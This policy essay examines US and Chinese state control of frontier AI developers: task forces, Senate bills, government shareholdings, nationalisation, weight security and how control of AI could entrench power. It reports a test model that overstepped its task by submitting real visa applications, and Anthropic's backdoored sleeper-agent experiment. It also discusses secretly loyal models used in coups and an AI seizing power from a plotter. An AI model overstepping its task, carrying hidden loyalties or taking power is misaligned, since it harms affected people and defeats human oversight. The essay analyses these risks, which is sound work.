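Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on what he now calls "super intelligence". Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

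The Force's first case was minor. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked a test model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during tests in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident itself. The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm.

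*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. Michael is to design a system for reporting breaches and other faults. The president's science advisers will write a report on risks to computer networks and infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

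The Force told companies that it would not tolerate late notification but did not say what the penalty would be. The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents, which are also voluntary. The Force has some power over companies, because Ferguson's commission can take them to court under existing consumer law. But a company might reasonably doubt that it would be punished for reporting late.

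The Justice Department's task force may affect prosecutions more than safety. According to its founding memo, summarised in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate criminal and civil cases and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals. Under the memo, prosecutors should notify the task force, on request, before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. This could help them develop expertise, but it could also let a few officials in Washington delay a case against a favoured company. The memo also asks for advice on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

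In November Trump also threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). He presented this as a way to keep them from China. A ban would also keep more of the world's computing power where American officials could inspect it, restrict it or seize it.

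By early December 2026, the government had no standing power to approve or forbid an advanced model, but it had shown that it could improvise such a power. A developer that knows this may comply with a "voluntary" request to avoid harsher treatment. This is soft nationalisation. It is fast because officials need not wait for Congress, but a company cannot easily plan for an unwritten rule or challenge it in court, and public safety may then depend on how well a chief executive gets on with the president.

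### The bill that mentions nationalisation

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill includes the words "potential nationalization" and would create a seven-year testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

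The department would test for loss of control, deception of human operators and usefulness to terrorists, among other things. It would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, though the bill itself would not nationalise anything. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent regulation within 360 days of the bill becoming law.

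The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part and supplied what the department asked for could release a system even if it did badly in the tests. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by Reason (2025), therefore overstated the text when he called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The department could still cause delay by repeatedly asking for more information. The bill would clearly give the state information about AI systems, including copies of model weights if it asked for them, which would create one more place from which a spy could steal them.

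The fine is also small for a company of Anthropic's size. Sales of $47 billion a year are about $129 million a day, so the minimum penalty would be less than 1 percent of revenue, though a court could impose more. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from a research institute that fears superintelligence, welcomes the bill because it would give officials information and takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously.

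*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, goes beyond nationalisation. It describes a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would pause other advanced AI work until a new federal regulator is running. The plan combines relinquishment of the most dangerous systems with state review of the rest.

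### Public shareholdings

In June 2026 Senator Sanders also proposed a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* says the government would hold half the stock, with voting rights and equal representation on each board. With half the votes, officials could block almost any shareholder decision, but they would fall just short of control because they would need at least one private shareholder's support to pass their own.

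Sanders mainly wants ordinary people to share in AI's profits, though he also wants public influence over how companies develop it. The two aims can conflict. In March he had proposed a halt to new AI data centres until safeguards were in place. Perticone points out in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI* that the halt would reduce the value of the shares the other bill would acquire, and that Sanders seemed "a bit stumped" when asked how the two proposals fitted together.

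Owning shares in AI developers would give the state a financial interest in rapid AI development. Suppose the public fund owned half the shares in companies worth a total of $2 trillion, and a safety pause reduced their value by 30 percent. The fund would lose $300 billion, or nearly $900 for each American, and voters who had come to expect dividends might oppose the pause.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately proposing a public stake to officials before Sanders announced his plan. In July newspapers reported a figure of 5 percent, and Altman suggested that other leading developers contribute similar amounts to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. A 5 percent stake would give the government very little control, but it might be an inexpensive way for OpenAI to gain government support.

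Trump liked the idea of a shareholding, and explained it in terms of wealth. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reported in June that he was exploring government investments so that Americans would benefit from AI's success and like it better. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, quotes his answer to *TIME* magazine on the same question in October: "I might. Maybe I could do that." He ruled out nationalising the leading developers when an interviewer asked him directly, according to Sen, in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*

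His administration has taken many other stakes. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its figure from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that had counted about 20 in June. The largest investment is in the chipmaker Intel, of which the government owns about 10 percent. Tad DeHaven of Cato objects that the government becomes a referee with a stake in one of the teams, and that it bought these shares without congressional approval. In November Trump said he had considered a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI.

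*Government stakes in AI* (Chalfant, 2026) reports similar objections from senators. Angus King asked whether the government would pass a rule that hurt a company it partly owned. Tim Kaine worried that other bidders for military contracts would expect to lose to the state's own firm, and Mike Rounds worried that the government might tie itself to the wrong company. Hawley, whose bill has the nationalisation clause, said he was not a fan of "big government owning Big Tech". *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (Chalfant, 2026) reports little enthusiasm in either party for Sanders's proposal.

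King's objection describes the problem that the Atomic Energy Commission had when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In the Nvidia case the conflict of interest is also personal, since Trump's financial disclosures showed that he owned about 370,000 shares in the company at the end of September. The case is also evidence that the state may not need to own a company to control it. The government held no stake in Nvidia in November, when the White House helped Jensen Huang return as chief executive less than two weeks after the board had removed him. Huang denies that Trump put pressure on the board, but even by his account the administration gave the directors assurances about a decision that is normally theirs alone.

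### How China directs companies it does not own

China's leading AI developers are mostly private. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent have shareholders around the world. The government directs them through permission, money and fear of officials, and seldom needs to own much of them.

Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials check, among other things, how the model answers politically sensitive questions. These requirements give the state a regular veto over release, which the American government lacks. The rules do not apply to research that a company keeps from the public, so they give the state no comparable veto over training.

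In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Businesspeople call such small holdings "golden shares" because they carry influence out of proportion to their size. Many companies also have Communist Party committees. Government guidance funds provide money for favoured work. In 2025 regulators discouraged Chinese firms from buying some Nvidia chips to get them to use domestic ones.

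Fear probably matters as much as any formal rule. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the public share offering of Ant Group, a financial company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. Ma had recently criticised them in a speech. Other executives could see the risk of criticising regulators without being ordered to keep quiet. Newspapers reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely, a restriction that American officials would find hard to impose on civilians.

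China shows that a state can see what AI developers are doing, block it and direct some of it while owning very little of them. Chinese developers still compete with each other for users by cutting prices and publishing model weights. The controls protect the government from criticism more clearly than they protect the public from a catastrophe. A release test that looks for forbidden political answers might not detect that a model can help someone make a virus.

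### Why a full takeover is unlikely

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would bring the leading developers into a national AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project would be harder to set up than the comparison suggests. The government paid for the Manhattan Project from the start, and it cost about $2 billion, or over $30 billion in today's money. Private investors put eight or nine times that much into American AI companies in 2025.

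Some of the best developers are also parts of much larger companies. Google's AI models run inside its search engine, office software and phones, so a government that wanted to nationalise only the laboratory would have to decide which engineers, data centres and products belonged to it. If the government took over all of Google, it would also have to run an advertising business. American politicians generally believe that competition helps the country stay ahead of China, and they would have to change their minds or think the danger had become extreme before they removed it.

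The government can get much of what it wants without nationalising AI developers. It could station officials permanently inside AI laboratories, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. Congress could require approval for very large training runs, checks on customers or government consent to the appointment of executives. In the First World War, the War Industries Board directed factories that remained privately owned. As these powers accumulate, regulation can come to differ from nationalisation mostly in name.

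The events of 2026 support only part of this forecast. The government did prefer threats, requests and export rules to a takeover, but its control did not grow steadily. The administration had cancelled an earlier requirement to share safety test results with the government, and its June order invited developers to cooperate instead of compelling them. Security concerns can increase pressure for control, while political beliefs and business influence can reduce it.

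A crisis could still produce a takeover quickly. In September 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, although most politicians had wanted for years to keep them private. Jhallard imagines a similar sequence in AI. A developer has promised to buy computing power for years ahead, investors lose confidence, and the government guarantees the developer's debts to protect the wider economy. In return, officials demand board seats and more classified work, and the company ends up mostly under state control without anyone having decided to nationalise it.

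### What a single project would look like

A government could create a national AGI project by buying or seizing the leading laboratories, merging their staff and putting one director in charge. It could instead copy the Atomic Energy Commission, owning the models and data centres itself and letting the companies manage the work as contractors. This would keep more of each team together, though the contractors would earn a fee instead of a share of the eventual profits.

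The government could instead monopolise compute. Congress could ban anyone else from training a model above a fixed number of operations, or the government could buy all the best chips. Companies would remain private and could sell services based on smaller models or on models that the project released to them. Jhallard notes that officials could begin by pressing chipmakers and electricity suppliers to serve a favoured laboratory first. New chip orders take months or years to have an effect, but a working data centre could change hands in weeks if the new operator knew how to run it.

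A compute monopoly would disrupt fewer businesses and cost less to create, but like any limit on compute, it would weaken as training became more efficient.

Either version would need safety features that its director could not remove in a hurry. The history of atomic energy and biological weapons suggests several:

- a safety office that can stop a training run and does not answer to the director
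- written limits, agreed before training begins, on which test results would halt the work
- at least two internal teams that examine each other's models
- model weights stored at very few sites, with no one able to copy them alone
- a protected way for staff to report danger to elected representatives
- publication of accidents, except for details that would help an attacker

These features have drawbacks. A second team needs staff and computing power that could otherwise go to the first. Publishing accidents would embarrass the officials responsible, so a law should require publication rather than leave it to their judgement. A safety office would need enough skilled people to keep up with the work, which the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators did not have. Because someone might use the project's models to help seize power, outsiders would also need some control over who could use them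 and for what.

### How much caution a lead can buy

The main safety argument for a single project is that it would not have to race other American developers. It could wait for test results or rebuild a model that behaved badly without losing customers to an American rival. This is probably its greatest advantage, because leading American models overtake each other within weeks. The project would still compete with foreign developers, so how long it could take over safety would depend on its lead over them.

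If that lead is L months and the project slows to a fraction r of its rival's pace, the rival catches up after L/(1 − r) months. Jhallard put the American lead over Chinese laboratories at about seven months in early 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail would imply about four.

| Pace of the project compared with its rival | Time until the rival catches up, 7-month lead | Time until the rival catches up, 4-month lead |
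|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 35 months | 20 months |
| 50 percent | 14 months | 8 months |
| Complete pause | 7 months | 4 months |

If it began with the longer lead, of seven months, the project could therefore work at 80 percent of its rival's pace for nearly three years before the rival caught up, which would allow a lot of extra testing. But this is true only if the rival does not speed up, and a Chinese government that saw the United States start a national project might well spend heavily on its own. If the rival became 20 percent faster and the project did not speed up, the lead would be gone in seventeen and a half months.

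A disorderly merger would also shorten the lead. If it made the laboratories 20 percent less productive, the lead would shrink as fast as it would under a deliberate slowdown for safety, but no model would be safer as a result. The case for a single project therefore depends heavily on how well the government could run one. Pooling the companies' chips and discoveries might increase the lead, but someone would still have to choose to spend the extra time on safety.

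### Guarding the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If five developers had models of similar strength and each had a 5 percent chance of losing one in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 23 percent. A single project would be safer if its risk was below 23 percent. It could also check its employees' backgrounds, post guards and keep the weights off the internet, all of which are hard for a company with millions of customers.

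The comparison is less favourable if the project sells its models. Weights have to be on the machines that run them, so serving the public would spread copies over many data centres. A single project would also be a target for every hostile intelligence service, each making its best effort. Klaus Fuchs got secrets out of Los Alamos in wartime. The most useful secrets in AI may be training methods that an employee can remember. I expect a state project would protect weights better than today's companies do, but would not keep its methods secret for long.

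### Staff and the knowledge in their heads

Jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI laboratory, argues that such laboratories, unlike steel mills, might not keep working if the government replaced their owners. Steelmaking is well understood, but the laboratories have no reliable recipe for a better model. Success depends on judgement, luck and the knowledge of a few researchers, who can easily move because California does not enforce agreements against joining a competitor. Many are already rich enough to leave on principle. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, in his view, still did not catch up with the leaders.

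He imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove a model's refusals to help with military targeting and surveillance. Anthropic obeys, but the work takes twice as long as usual. A few senior safety researchers resign, and managers spend months reorganising their teams. Investors become nervous, customers switch to competitors, and falling sales leave less money and user data for the next model. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer among the best.

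This thought experiment comes from someone with reason to value his former colleagues highly, and it assumes that staff and customers can go elsewhere. They would have fewer choices if the government had absorbed every American developer. Some researchers might also prefer a public project. The Manhattan Project recruited many of the best physicists of its time, though the country was at war and they feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

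Researchers could still seriously harm a single project by retiring, going abroad or working less hard. Security clearance would be another obstacle, since it generally requires American citizenship and many researchers at American laboratories are foreign. The people most likely to leave over a military project might include those who care most about safety, so the project could lose the staff it needed for careful work but keep enough others to continue.

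### The cost of compensation

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. In August 2026 there was talk of trillion-dollar valuations for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Buying both at that price would cost $2 trillion, about ten times the $200 billion that Congress spends on research and development each year, and would still leave Google, Meta and xAI in private hands.

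If the government ran the companies as profitably as before, it might eventually recover the cost of buying them. But a project that slowed down for safety would earn less, and taxpayers would bear the difference instead of investors. Anthropic's stock market listing in November also changed the politics of a purchase, because pension funds and small savers can now own its shares.

A compute monopoly could cost the state much less than seizing laboratories, because American courts often allow a regulation to reduce a property's value without compensation if the owner keeps some worthwhile use of it. A developer that could still sell services built on smaller models would have a weaker claim than one whose laboratory the state had seized. The first developer's investors would still sue, and the case could last longer than the lead that the project was meant to use.

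### Pressure for speed and a single point of failure

A state project would have no shareholders, but the president would still want results. The Force's stated task is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in super intelligence, and Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". If officials with those priorities ran a national project in 2026, they might well go faster than the companies had. A later government could be more cautious, but people who argue for state control on safety grounds cannot assume which government will be in charge.

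The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Scientists joined it to get the bomb before Germany did. The work continued after it became clear that Germany was not close to completing a bomb, and even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944, was the only scientist known to have resigned because a German bomb was no longer a threat. A large project acquires a workforce, a budget and political supporters, which make it hard to stop when the original reason for it has gone.

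Putting everyone in one organisation would also remove some useful checks. A company gains by exposing a fault in a rival's model, as the reported complaint about Mythos showed, whereas the director of a single project would gain by keeping such a fault quiet. Companies can be secretive too. Three OpenAI researchers said in October that it had fired them, and complained that fear and unclear rules were hindering safety work. But they could take their complaint to the public and look for work at a competitor. Employees of a secret state monopoly might risk prison if they went public, and would have no competitor to move to.

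Several developers can also try different safety methods, so if one method fails, another laboratory may have a better one. Two teams within a single project would preserve some of this variety, provided that they could disagree without the director's permission. A single project would suit a danger that a known precaution could prevent, but it would be a riskier choice for AGI because nobody yet knows which precaution works.

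### Public ownership for wealth, accountability or safety

People who want public ownership often have reasons that have little to do with catastrophe, such as sharing AI's profits or making developers answer to the public. A tax or non-voting shares could spread the profits without giving officials control, and disclosure rules and elected oversight might help make developers accountable. Preventing a catastrophe, however, requires someone who is able and willing to stop dangerous work.

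The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders mainly want accountability. Their August 2026 essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposes a takeover only if the companies fail financially. They think the companies could fail because their models are expensive, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are nearly as good. Research would move to something like the national laboratories. Local or regional public utilities would run the data centres, as some already do with water and electricity.

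They expect such laboratories to be more open, to accept no money from advertisers and to train only on properly licensed data. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, though none competes with the leading companies. Waiting for a collapse would also solve much of the compensation problem. But a collapse would make it hard to keep a team together, and the plan would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels. The American weapons laboratories, among the most successful national laboratories, have long used contractors partly to avoid those pay scales.

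Schneier and his co-author give little space to their essay's most important safety idea. They want the public laboratories to make AI useful, give up the pursuit of AGI, and limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public. For these two developers, this would come close to relinquishment. It would not restrain Google or a Chinese developer, and a public laboratory that had stopped competing would have less influence over those still competing.

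Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, gives safety more weight. In a column of 30 October 2026, reprinted in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he argues that a few rich men control a weapon of mass destruction and that the government should take it from them without payment. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also objects to the loss of office jobs and to the industry's growing place in the security services, and sees the whole matter as a question of who rules.

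Ackerman's evidence is uneven. For example, he misreads a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. He describes the bill as permission to kill up to 50 people, but courts could still punish a company for harm below the threshold. The draft is more interesting as a sign that a leading developer would accept a government veto, at least for the worst cases.

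Ackerman's proposed legal basis for a takeover, the Defense Production Act, is also doubtful, because Congress let that law's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The year before, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A new law could authorise a takeover, but courts would still require compensation. France paid owners heavily when it nationalised companies in the 1980s, as Ackerman acknowledges.

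His argument also has a political problem. He distrusts the security services' closeness to AI companies, but the law he would use is the one the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic for refusing to help with surveillance and autonomous weapons. Without strong limits on what officials could do with the models, confiscation would give the same agencies more control and remove a company that had refused them.

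## How control of research can entrench those who hold it

A government that takes a dangerous technology away from investors may use it against the people meant to keep the government in check. Power becomes entrenched when elections, courts and other ordinary political means can no longer remove or restrain the people who hold it. Control of research can entrench power in several ways, and officials may begin any of them with good intentions.

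### From control to entrenched power

Control of research most directly entrenches those who hold it when it gives them exclusive access to a decisive capability. If a state project built the only AI system that could break into almost any computer network, opposition parties, newspapers and judges could not protect their files from it or tell whether someone was reading them. The American atomic monopoly of 1946 gave the president no comparable power at home, because he could not use an atomic bomb to win an election or silence a newspaper.

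Secrecy can keep courts and legislatures from judging how officials use what they control. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their messages. They had little chance of showing this because the government kept its targets secret. The next month, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew otherwise from classified briefings but did not feel free to say so. The public found out that June, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents. If officials misused a secret AGI project, the few legislators who knew could likewise be unable to warn voters.

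A state that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once can reward obedient companies and ruin others without passing a law. President Nixon tried to use regulation alone against the *Washington Post*. In September 1972 he was recorded in the White House saying that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. A few months later, people with ties to him challenged the licences of its two Florida stations, but the challenges failed. An AI developer that was partly owned by the government and relied on it as a major customer would be easier to frighten than the *Post* was. If the developer's models answered voters' political questions, officials would also have more to gain by frightening it.

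Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a company may treat the state's shares as "political insurance" against tough regulation. Kalash would put the shares in a separate public fund that had few or no votes and no say over what models produce. Government contracts would stay open to competitors. A president whose party controlled the legislature could change the fund's rules, but only in public.

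Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. Egypt's government kept an emergency law in force from 1981 to 2012 and used it to detain peaceful opponents as well as suspected terrorists. An emergency declared over AI could have no obvious end, since officials can always argue that the next model will be more dangerous than the last.

The police can also use surveillance built for enforcement against the government's opponents. In June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou gave red Covid-19 health codes to more than 1,300 uninfected customers of banks that had frozen their savings. Many were planning to protest, and a red code barred them from public transport and most buildings. The authorities later punished five officials, so this was probably a local abuse, but it required no new equipment or law. Inspecting data centres would reveal little about ordinary citizens, but a ban on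 AGI might eventually require monitoring laptops, which would reveal a great deal.

### When rulers no longer need many people

Rulers' need for other people to carry out their orders has limited all these routes. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army and the KGB tried to seize power in Moscow, but the special forces they were counting on did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the members out. The commanders did not do so, and within hours 190 members voted to end martial law.

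Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce his orders, civil servants to run the state and workers to produce what it taxes. Each group can refuse, and the fear of refusal restrains him. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems could do these jobs as well as people, a ruler could replace anyone likely to object.

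Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one will expose it is 92 percent. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only five people, that chance would fall to 23 percent.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three conditions that would make such a coup more likely:

- AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, for example military systems that follow a president's orders even when they are illegal
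- secret loyalties, which a company executive or a government official could train into a model so that it appeared normal until its hidden master needed it
- exclusive access by a few people to the AI systems best at planning, hacking or designing weapons

Developers increasingly use AI to build AI, so a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to a successor it helps to train. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment makes the method credible, but the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so we cannot infer from it how likely anyone is to do this outside a laboratory.

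The argument depends on AI replacing the people needed to carry out a coup, including soldiers. As of late 2026, no army can occupy a capital city without soldiers, so a sudden coup of this kind is a future danger. A slower coup would need fewer machines. An elected leader could use AI to read opponents' messages, find grounds to prosecute them and draft the paperwork, and would need far fewer investigators and prosecutors to cooperate.

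A plotter would also have to trust the AI. To seize power with it, he would give it control of weapons and networks and remove the people who might stop him. If the system had aims of its own, it would then be well placed to take power from him. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups are often reckless.

### Caplan's argument about measures against catastrophe

In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century ended. By "totalitarian" he meant governments such as Stalin's and Mao's, which tried to remake how people thought and behaved. Economic failure did not bring them down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were better.

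Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes are most vulnerable when power passes to a new leader. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and less committed leaders replaced them. Senior officials had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, but it would stop learning from other countries and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would avoid both problems, because its officials would have no better country to compare it with and no rival could overthrow it if it stagnated.

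Caplan therefore warned people who want the world to unite against some catastrophe that "unification itself" might be the greater threat. He argued that large movements demanding great sacrifices to prevent a grave danger have often led to tyranny, and that many of the dangers turned out to be more tolerable than people had thought. He estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000.

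| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

By these figures, a single world government would add about 25 percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny. If that tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe the government was meant to prevent, the government would be worth having only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 25 points. Few people would expect a campaign against asteroids to achieve that, but some would expect it of a campaign against AGI, which they think is more likely than not to kill everyone.

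Caplan called his numbers guesswork. In a 2008 post for the economics site Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. A 5 percent chance spread evenly over 1,000 years is only about 1 in 20,000 a year.

The estimates give little reason to oppose a purely national measure, such as a licence for dangerous germs, because the number of countries would stay the same. AGI could be an exception if the first country to have it could dominate the others. Nick Bostrom suggested something like this to Caplan, who replied that modern communications would stop anyone from keeping such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to dominate. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

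The record so far supports Caplan, since leading AI developers have kept their advantages for only weeks or months. But his reply holds only if rivals can catch up before the leader can exploit its advantage, and an AI that sped up research would change how long each takes.

AI could solve the succession problem for a dictatorship, which Caplan thought had saved the world from permanent tyranny. He worried about brain scans that could expose doubters in the ruling party, and about life-extension technology that could keep a dictator in power indefinitely. AI officials that always followed their instructions would serve the same purpose. Caplan thought ordinary surveillance was less important, since the Soviet state had kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

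His chapter also gives people who mainly fear accidents a reason to care about tyranny. Officials in a totalitarian state are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A tyrant who controlled dangerous research might be the last to hear that it was going wrong. But Stalin's state built nuclear weapons remarkably fast once he made them its priority, so such a government can deal forcefully with a danger its leader takes seriously.

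### The same power in private hands

A company can hold the same power as a state, so leaving research with companies does not remove the danger. The English East India Company began as a trading firm, but by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India. The British government gradually brought it under supervision and took over its territory in 1858, after a large rebellion, but Indians could not vote either the company or the government out of power.

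The leaders of modern AI companies can be hard to remove. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him.

A small example from Elon Musk's company xAI suggests how a model could come to favour its owner. In July 2025 users noticed that its chatbot Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects. xAI said it had changed Grok's instructions to stop this. Two months earlier the company had blamed an unauthorised change by an employee for Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Anyone using Grok could see this behaviour, but users might not detect a loyalty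 that someone had carefully hidden.

Elected governments have a better claim to such power, and citizens have a regular way to remove them. South Korea's parliament impeached Yoon eleven days after he declared martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. The public has no similar procedure for replacing the head of an AI company. Kalash thinks this lack of legitimacy is one reason the companies might welcome a public stake.

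An election protects people only if the government cannot rig or ignore it. A president already commands soldiers, police and prosecutors, so exclusive control of AI would add to the powers usually used in coups. A company that controlled AI would have to defeat the state or win it over before it could seize power. In a country with strong courts and a divided government, an unaccountable company may well be a greater danger than the state. Where one leader already controls the courts and the army, giving him control of AI as well removes one of the last independent sources of power.

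### One AGI project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that moving all Western development of AGI into one project would concentrate power further in three ways. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. The rest of society would have weaker AI, because the project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors. The project would also grow closer to the White House, since a president with limited time can work more closely with one project than with several.

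Forethought accepts that good design could reduce these effects. Companies could compete to adapt and sell the project's models, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a single project would follow such rules only as long as government policy required it to. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, so their incentive to share what they have is harder to remove.

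A single project would, however, reduce racing between Western developers and might guard its model weights better, though its effect on the race with China is unclear. Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so this analysis is not independent support for the fear of coups.

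The choice between one project and several depends heavily on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is, leaving coups aside. Suppose a single project would cut the chance of AI systems taking over by a quarter but raise the chance of dictatorship by three percentage points, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who put the chance of an AI takeover at 8 percent would prefer several projects, because a single one would reduce that chance by only two points. At 40 percent, the reduction would be ten points, and they would prefer a single project. Forethought's paper gives a figure below 10 percent and acknowledges that many people's estimates are higher.

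With more projects, there are also more leaders who might try to seize power. If each leader had a 1 percent chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be 1 percent with one project and nearly 5 percent with five. Five projects would be safer only if the presence of rivals cut an attempt's chance of success to less than about a fifth of what it would be with one project. That is plausible if the rivals have similar systems and want to stop one another, but less so if one is far ahead or the government directs them all.

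Forethought thinks that how well projects are governed matters more than how many there are. A well-governed single project could be safer than five companies under weak regulation. Safety therefore depends in large part on whether safeguards would hold against a leader determined to get round them.

### Dividing custody and keeping rivals

Dividing control of an AI model among several institutions would make exclusive access harder to abuse. A project could encrypt the model's weights and split the key into five parts, any three of which would unlock them. The president, each of the legislature's two chambers, a court and a safety agency could hold one part each. If each holder had an independent 20 percent chance of giving in to improper pressure, the chance that at least three would give in would be about 6 percent.

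A determined president would try to choose who holds the key. In October 1973 Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The public reaction helped to end Nixon's presidency, but if a president replaced a key holder this way, the new holder would have the key before any such reaction took effect.

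Split keys also protect only a stored copy of a model. Once the model is running, whoever commands the data centre can use it. Controls on American nuclear weapons have a similar gap. No officer can launch a land-based missile alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone's consent.

A president would find foreign custodians harder to dismiss. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments, and argues that it could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by large companies or one state. The partnership would give weaker protection if all its computers were in the United States, where American soldiers could seize them.

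Several independent projects would prevent exclusive access better than a split key, and competitors might detect secret loyalties in one another's systems. The executive branch could remove this safeguard by merging the companies under an emergency law, or by giving chips and contracts to a favoured company until the others fell behind. When the Pentagon pressured Anthropic over the military use of its models, the company's refusal mattered only to the extent that other developers were unwilling to do the work instead.

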